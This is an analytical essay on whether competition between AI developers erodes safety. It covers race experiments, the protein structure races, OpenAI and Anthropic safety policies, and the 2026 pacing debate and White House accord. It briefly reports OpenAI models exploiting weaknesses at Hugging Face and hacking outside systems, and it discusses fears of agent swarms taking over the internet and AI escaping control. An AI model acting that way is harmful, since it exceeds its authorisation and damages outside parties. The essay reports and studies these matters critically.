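Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used real people instead of Han's simulated players. They recruited them online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The Safe option again moved a player one step, and the Unsafe option 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more currency units per round than Safe, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared them.

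Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the player's share of Unsafe choices. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, so a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

The rules imply the following average earnings per player when both players behave in the same way:

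| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

At 90%, mutual haste is ruinous for the players themselves. Participants still chose Unsafe frequently.

The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not pick out whichever pattern appeared later. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected each person's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group later to test a prediction that differences would be clearer at low risk. The typical frequency of Unsafe choices was higher in that group, but after the first round, the risk level had no significant direct effect once the analysis accounted for how the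 race had gone.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. If the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next by a little over 80%. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, that raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

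The evidence that people take more risk when behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded each participant's first move. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates do not show that a lead made them more careful.

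The researchers looked for these patterns after their main hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need confirmation in a new experiment. They also don't establish cause. A rival's Unsafe move may be a response to something the participant did two rounds earlier, in which case both players are reacting to a shared history.

A simulation in the paper suggests that people respond less strongly to payoffs than theorists often assume. When simulated players strongly favour whatever earns more, they always play Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, but at 90% they start with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation best fits the real participants' behaviour when payoffs influence players only weakly and players often try something else at random.

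### From volunteers to companies

We can't tell from the experiment how much competition reduces care, because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed. To measure this, the researchers would have had to let some people play alone or shrink the gap between first and second prize. Earlier experiments on contests did vary conditions like these. Fernández Domingos and Han, who reviewed them, report that people often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the contest is closer to winner-takes-all, although the effect depends on the contest's details.

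A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The game therefore can't show whether people would be more careful if strangers were in danger, or less careful because somebody else would bear the loss.

Companies differ from the volunteers in ways that could push the result in either direction. A company has lawyers, a reputation to protect and perhaps a safety team that can object to a launch, but it also has investors and much more money at stake. Its decisions come from an organization rather than one person. The volunteers could also see each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk, whereas a developer can see that a rival has launched a product but usually can't see how carefully the rival tested it.

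That difference matters most for copying, because copying can spread caution as well as carelessness. In the experiment, a rival's Safe move made participants more likely to switch to Safe. If companies behaved the same way, one developer's restraint could spread, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hope, but only if its rivals could see and believe it. A developer that wrongly suspects its rivals of cutting corners might start cutting corners too.

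### Scientists who race to publish

Evidence from real careers comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) study the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures. The archive is unusually suitable for measuring haste because it records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the finished structure. It also scores each structure on how well the model fits the experimental data, which measures the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

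Hill and Stein could not assign scientists to races at random, so they estimated which proteins were most worth racing for. They used characteristics a researcher would know before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would receive. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

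Teams were 4 percentage points more likely to race each other to finish the promising structures, an increase of about 60%. They finished them roughly two and a half months sooner, cutting 11% from the typical 1.8 years. The structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, equivalent to a drop from the middle of the ranking to about the 24th percentile if quality follows a bell curve.

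Hill and Stein took the size and complexity of each structure into account, since important proteins may also be harder to solve, and the effect on quality shrank by only a tenth. The effect also remained when they compared different projects by the same lead scientist, so it isn't just that careless scientists choose fashionable proteins.

Their most persuasive check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only 19% of these groups' structures lead to a published paper, compared with 83% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the poor quality of promising structures, these groups should have had the same trouble with them. But the quality of their work fell less steeply as structures became more promising, and they spent slightly more time, rather than less, on the promising ones. The comparison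 isn't perfect, because these groups tend to work on simpler proteins and differ from university laboratories in other ways.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared to be. Those who believed they had strong competition reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. The survey measured what scientists reported rather than what they did, but the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to the difficulty of the project. Together with the archive data, the experiment is good evidence that competition itself lowers quality.

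Scientists who lose a race to publish still get much of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations than the winners and were less likely to publish in top journals. If a gap of this size can make scientists hurry, an AI company's haste doesn't show that it faces a winner-takes-all contest.

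The harm in structural biology is also easier to repair than many of the harms people fear from AI. Later teams usually recover most of the lost quality by redoing the work, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer, by contrast, may not get a second attempt if its system escapes its control.

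### Testing under time pressure

The closest equivalent to a rushed protein structure would be a safety test that a developer shortens to launch before a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described pressure on their testing schedules, but neither attributed it to a rival's launch.

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed several shortcomings in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, which could make a dangerous model look safer than it is. The company had also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and said the extra time had improved them. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This shows that a deadline can make tests worse. But Anthropic had set the deadline itself, as a safety measure, so the case is weak evidence about competition.

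The second example is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often and therefore needed automated tests suited to a faster pace, with deeper investigations from time to time. It attributed the pace to technical progress that made new capabilities possible with less training. Competition may have contributed, but showing this would require comparing a company's testing schedule before and after it learned of a rival's plans.

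### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' safety policies are more explicit about competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, with severe harm defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to such harm.

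A section of the framework on "marginal risk" deals with a rival that releases a model with one of these capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability. It may do so only under the following conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
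- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards can achieve less once somebody else has created the danger. The last condition prevents the spiral in the Armstrong model, where each team undercuts the other, because OpenAI may approach its rival's standard but not go below it. A sufficiently careless rival could still lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a great deal. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the extra risk is meaningful, although it has a commercial interest in the answer.

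The clause shows that OpenAI foresaw competitive pressure on its safeguards and said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard. In May 2026, OpenAI said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was planning to revise the framework.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped an existing safety commitment. Under its original 2023 policy, it had promised to stop developing or releasing models that crossed certain risk thresholds unless it had adequate protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company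 also cited the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot adopt alone. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, attributes the change to a collective-action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

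An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The first two commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
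| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | "Meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, although it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations outside the table. This is close to what the Armstrong model predicts, since a leader in that model can take full precautions only when its lead is long enough. But the third commitment shows that comparison with rivals can also raise standards, if the improvement takes few resources.

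Zvi, in a commentary on the new policy titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, also describes an initially negative reaction in its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But it stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and that it introduced public reports on the overall risk from its models.

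Of all the evidence about frontier developers, Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy comes closest to showing that competition weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself gives competition as a reason. But companies do not always know or disclose their real motives, and blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a pause would be expensive. Anthropic also gives other reasons, including the difficulty of specifying in advance which safeguards future models will need. Even if competition weakened the commitment, showing that it made Anthropic's conduct more dangerous would require a case in which the old policy would have stopped a model that the new one allowed.

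### When OpenAI stopped

If competition left developers no choice, none of them would stop while their rivals continued. OpenAI did so more than once in 2026.

The first interruption followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately paused some of its research systems, including those in which its most capable models could execute code. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model under development, had a Critical capability for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

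In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by being rewarded for successful attempts. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

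OpenAI then began to treat such interruptions as normal practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company pauses internal training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back, and acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

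OpenAI attributes these pauses to the Hugging Face incident and to the growing abilities of its models, and in Astra's case its own written rules also required stronger safeguards. Competition did not cause the pauses, and OpenAI did not wait for everyone else to slow down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August announcement with Meta's acceleration. So a frontier developer can stop for at least a couple of weeks without an agreement, even at considerable cost.

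It is harder to say how careful OpenAI would have been without rivals. Before July, it monitored what it considered the riskiest work but not every training run in which models used tools. Competition may have discouraged it from closing that gap earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say so, and it could also have left the gap because it simply misjudged the danger. The pauses were also short compared with the delays in Gan's model, where a common rule would add more than four years. They show that a developer can stop despite competition, but it might still stop later, or for less time, than it would without close rivals.

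## Whether a rival's haste justifies taking the same risk

OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop for a while, so a developer that continues work it thinks is dangerous needs a reason. The usual reason is that somebody will build the technology regardless, and that it is better for a careful developer to build it first.

This is a stronger argument than an appeal to the size of the prize, because it accounts for the hazard externality. The developer claims that outsiders are safer with it in the race than without it, and if that is true, Greene's charge of selfishness doesn't apply. But the claim holds only if rivals will carry on whatever the developer does, the developer is more careful than they are, and its presence doesn't make them much more reckless.

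### Anthropic's "middle way"

Amodei (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore looked for a "middle way" of building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting companies to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

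Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how the race to the top should work. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concludes that a company run this way can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

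Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in his resignation thread that people there understood the risks well and were still racing to get there first, because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces the thread in Turkish.

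A careful developer could make people safer by winning, so that its system takes the place of a more dangerous one, or by improving its rivals' behaviour, which might work even if it never won.

### When joining the race lowers the danger

Suppose one developer is building a powerful AI alone, with a 10% risk of catastrophe (the numbers here are invented). A more careful developer is considering entering the race. Its risk would be 8%, it would have an even chance of winning, and only the winner's system would be used.

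If the rival carried on exactly as before, the total risk would fall to the average of 8% and 10%, which is 9%. But the rival now has somebody to beat and may cut corners. If $r$ is the rival's risk once it is racing, entry lowers the total only when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8\%+\tfrac{1}{2}\times r<10\%,\quad\text{which means}\quad r<12\%.$$

So a careful newcomer can make its rival slightly more reckless and still reduce the total risk. But if the rival's risk rises to 15%, the total becomes 11.5%, and everyone would have been safer if the newcomer had stayed out.

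The margin depends on the newcomer's chance of winning. If the chance is $w$, the rival's risk can rise by at most

$$\frac{w}{1-w}\times(10\%-8\%).$$

With a one-in-four chance of winning, that is only two-thirds of a percentage point. A newcomer that is unlikely to win can hardly justify entering the race by its own carefulness, and has to rely on making its rival safer. If its example lowered the rival's risk to 7%, the newcomer would reduce the total risk even with no chance of winning.

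The 8% must also be the newcomer's risk under competitive pressure, which may be higher than the risk it planned to take. If the race pushes the newcomer's risk up to 11% while the rival's stays at 10%, entry raises the total risk to 10.5%. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and explained the decision partly by competition, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

The most important assumption is that only the winner's system goes into use. If both developers release their systems, people face the risks from both. If those risks are independent and stay at 8% and 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.92 × 0.90, or 17.2%. To bring the total back to 10%, the newcomer would have to reduce its rival's risk to about 2%.

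The "better us than them" argument therefore also assumes that the winner takes all, because being first protects people only if it keeps the more dangerous system out of use or makes it harmless. Amodei suggests one way this might happen. He expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

Nobody can observe what Anthropic's rivals would have done without Anthropic, so nobody knows the real numbers. In Anthropic's favour, when it promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise within a day. But Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

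### Objections to entering

Critics take that admission as the main reason to stay out. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. That trade is not worth making if, as Zvi believes, even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

A defender can reply that another developer adds less risk when the race is already crowded. Gan's model partly supports this, since a fourth developer adds much less risk than a third. But each developer in a crowded race is also less likely to win, so a newcomer's caution does less good. The defender has a stronger case for a company already in the race, because leaving would not undo the acceleration it has caused, and its staff might take their knowledge to less careful rivals.

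Another objection is that the belief that others will not stop is partly self-fulfilling. Coxon wrote that trying to hurry through the danger should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He was optimistic about coordination and thought OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had made it more feasible for American developers to agree on pace.

A self-fulfilling belief can still be correct, though, and a developer that gives it up alone may fall behind. That is a fair objection to demanding that a single company stop, but not to proposing that they all stop together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the expectation that others will slow down can also be self-fulfilling. A developer that is hurrying only because of its rivals should therefore want an agreement, help make it verifiable and avoid telling everyone that it is impossible.

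The people at risk have also not agreed to it. Suppose a careless contractor is about to blast rock beside a village, and a more careful one takes over the job. The villagers are safer than before, but they might have preferred no blasting, and neither contractor asked them. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon argued that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

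The careful contractor can answer that the villagers hadn't agreed to the greater danger either. This is a good answer if he has lowered the danger and could not have stopped the blasting. But he judges both questions himself, and he is paid to do the job. Amodei accepts part of the objection. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate, but Anthropic continues to build AI in the meantime.

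All this assumes that the race will happen with or without the careful developer. If a joint slowdown could bring the risk down to 3%, lowering it from 10% to 9% by joining the race would be a weak defence of racing. In September 2026, the companies and governments involved argued publicly about whether such a slowdown was possible.

### The dispute of September 2026

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on September 8. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises his interview with The Wall Street Journal, reports that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. But he thought companies would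 inevitably compromise on safety while they competed with each other and with Chinese firms. He came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

A researcher who quit Anthropic suggested in a thread that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

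Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether it was right to stay. His case shows that people can continue this work while believing that it might be catastrophic, which is consistent with the "better us than them" argument.

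Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was helping to build its successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Safety researchers can learn far more from current models, so they could now make good use of an extra year or two.

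His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The other two need partners.

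The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* notes that Anthropic had already urged a slowdown or suspension in June, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. After Amodei's call, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed with him, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the call.

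Several of the rivals whose haste supposedly left no alternative said within days that they favoured going slower. This weakens the claim that rivals will never wait, but it is easy to say this without acting on it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding back a finished model protects the public from its misuse but doesn't slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

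Trump rejected a slowdown in remarks in Doonbeg on September 13. The next day he called the warnings a hoax during a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, at a conference in Los Angeles. He also asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

China's government objected for a different reason. Amodei had asked for cooperation with China, but he had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo also said that all parties should work together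 on AI.

Amodei's two requests are consistent from an American point of view, since a country with a longer lead can slow down more without losing it. To China, a proposal to slow down together while the United States withholds equipment looks like a proposal that China stay behind.

### Does a worried company need permission?

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, replied most directly to Amodei. He wrote on September 13 that he supported the companies' decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The next day, he told CBS News that a company that couldn't control its technology shouldn't build it, and that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or let someone else lead Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step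 Aside'*.

Sacks is right that a company needs no one's permission to pause, as OpenAI had already done so for some of its training. Amodei's point is that one company's restraint does not stop the others. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. This suggests that a worried company should not dismiss its own restraint as useless, although the public cannot rely on it.

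Companies that want to slow down together may need the government's permission, because competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least enable them, for this reason. It also quotes Sacks telling the companies to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

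The charge that an agreement to slow down would amount to a cartel has some merit. Customers lose when companies agree to improve their products more slowly, just as they lose when companies agree to raise prices. But an agreement to slow down could also protect outsiders from danger, which ordinary price-fixing does not. A government would have to check that the agreement provided this protection and wasn't just a way for the companies to save money.

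Sacks's advice is harder to reconcile with his views on China. He told CBS News that if "we just pause all development, they will race ahead". But if Anthropic and OpenAI each took his advice and slowed down out of caution, much of America's frontier AI development would slow without any promise from China to do the same. Someone who feared that China would race ahead would have a reason to prefer a negotiated slowdown to companies slowing down on their own.

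Sacks would rely on product liability, the rule that a company must pay for harm its products cause, instead of an approval regime. He pointed out that AI companies already face enormous claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that strict European rules on product liability start to apply on December 9, 2026.

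Liability makes a company count harm to others as a cost of its own, which reduces the hazard externality. It works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and a court can't compensate people killed in a catastrophe. Even for smaller harms, liability may not stop competing firms from releasing too early, as Choi and colleagues found. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to keep existing liability and add regulation.

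### What the White House accord requires

The government's response came on September 29, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls, which Infosecurity Magazine lists:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
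2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. They acknowledged that turning the measures into law might later make sense, but committed to the measures either way, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

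Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it neither appoints a government auditor nor sets a common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and decide what counts as passing. No Chinese company took part. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

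Above all, the accord puts no limit on speed. A developer can satisfy all four layers and still race, so the accord doesn't remove the reason Amodei gives for needing coordination. It may help indirectly if the outside evaluators let companies see how careful their rivals are. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

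Basu also describes a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, an internal team like the one in the second layer would help only if executives had to listen to it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

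Anthropic announced its first embedded team on October 15. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks this was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

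Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. A middle tier sees less but can publish without Anthropic's consent. The lowest tier, which includes the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and that they can examine evidence that would help criminals or competitors if Anthropic published it.

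Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison because bank examiners are backed by the state and can threaten fines. He also argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the people they work beside earn will eventually apply to join them, while evaluators who earn as much will depend on the same investors. He expects something closer to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its compliant auditor, Arthur Andersen.

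The small number of researchers is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, although he thought the arrangement was better than none.

The evaluators have no power to stop a company that wants to race, so these criticisms are strongest if we expect that of them and weaker if their job is to tell outsiders what is happening. METR has published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But that finding supports Amodei's public case for pacing, so a better test of METR's independence would be whether it publishes a finding that Anthropic wants to keep quiet.

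### The proposals of late November

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei moves from voluntary steps to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the essay's five proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

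The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a version of it on its own, but for only 14 days. It has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how much restraint Anthropic is willing to show before its rivals have to do the same. Amodei calls the shorter period an experiment and says it may grow. Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing to 85 would have been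 a more accurate comparison.

Even the longer wait might achieve little. Gould and Bostock tested both waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, so on this estimate most of the delay would have to come from his other proposals, such as the safety thresholds.

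Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

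Only the first reason concerns rivals. Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei says yes, the rivals' haste is the real justification for Anthropic's work, and a verifiable agreement would remove that justification. If he says no, Anthropic would continue even without a race, and would have to defend the risk by citing the benefits of AI and the quality of its own safety work.

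### Who would gain from the rules

Sacks and others suspect that the proposals would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Townhall's column calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of its regulators. An audit costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so the large company can afford it more easily. The column also claims that investors in Anthropic fund much of the movement for AI regulation, and notes that the September essay never mentioned product liability. Amodei later asked to keep liability in full, which answers the complaint about liability.

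Exempting small companies from the rules would also partly address the worry about them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic had published earlier in 2026. Its rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A typical start-up would be exempt unless it grew into a serious competitor.

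Large companies that are behind have more to fear. If every developer slows down equally, the order stays the same, and today's leaders have longer to sign up customers. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but concludes that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic.

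That would be a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail to reduce the danger. Some versions would also slow the leader most. Anthropic's waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier of capabilities, so a developer that is behind could use its newest model for research immediately and catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose such a rule, although a 14-day wait is a small sacrifice.

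## How the race has been used to excuse breaking the law

The rules Amodei proposed in November are not yet in force, but developers already have to obey laws on trade secrets, copyright and air pollution. Obeying them takes time and money, so a company that believes it is in a race has a reason to want them relaxed, or to ignore them.

In March 2025, OpenAI openly invoked the race in a submission to the White House, which had asked for ideas for a national AI plan. It urged the government to protect American developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material under fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use whatever data they liked while American companies lost fair use.

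A company that asks a government for a favourable rule has to give its reasons, authors can answer them, and officials decide. If the company breaks a rule instead, it decides alone, and the people harmed usually find out afterwards. OpenAI's submission only partly counts as asking first, because OpenAI was already training on copyrighted text and several authors and newspapers were suing it. But OpenAI maintained that existing law allowed the training, so in its view it was asking the government to keep a rule rather than to forgive a breach.

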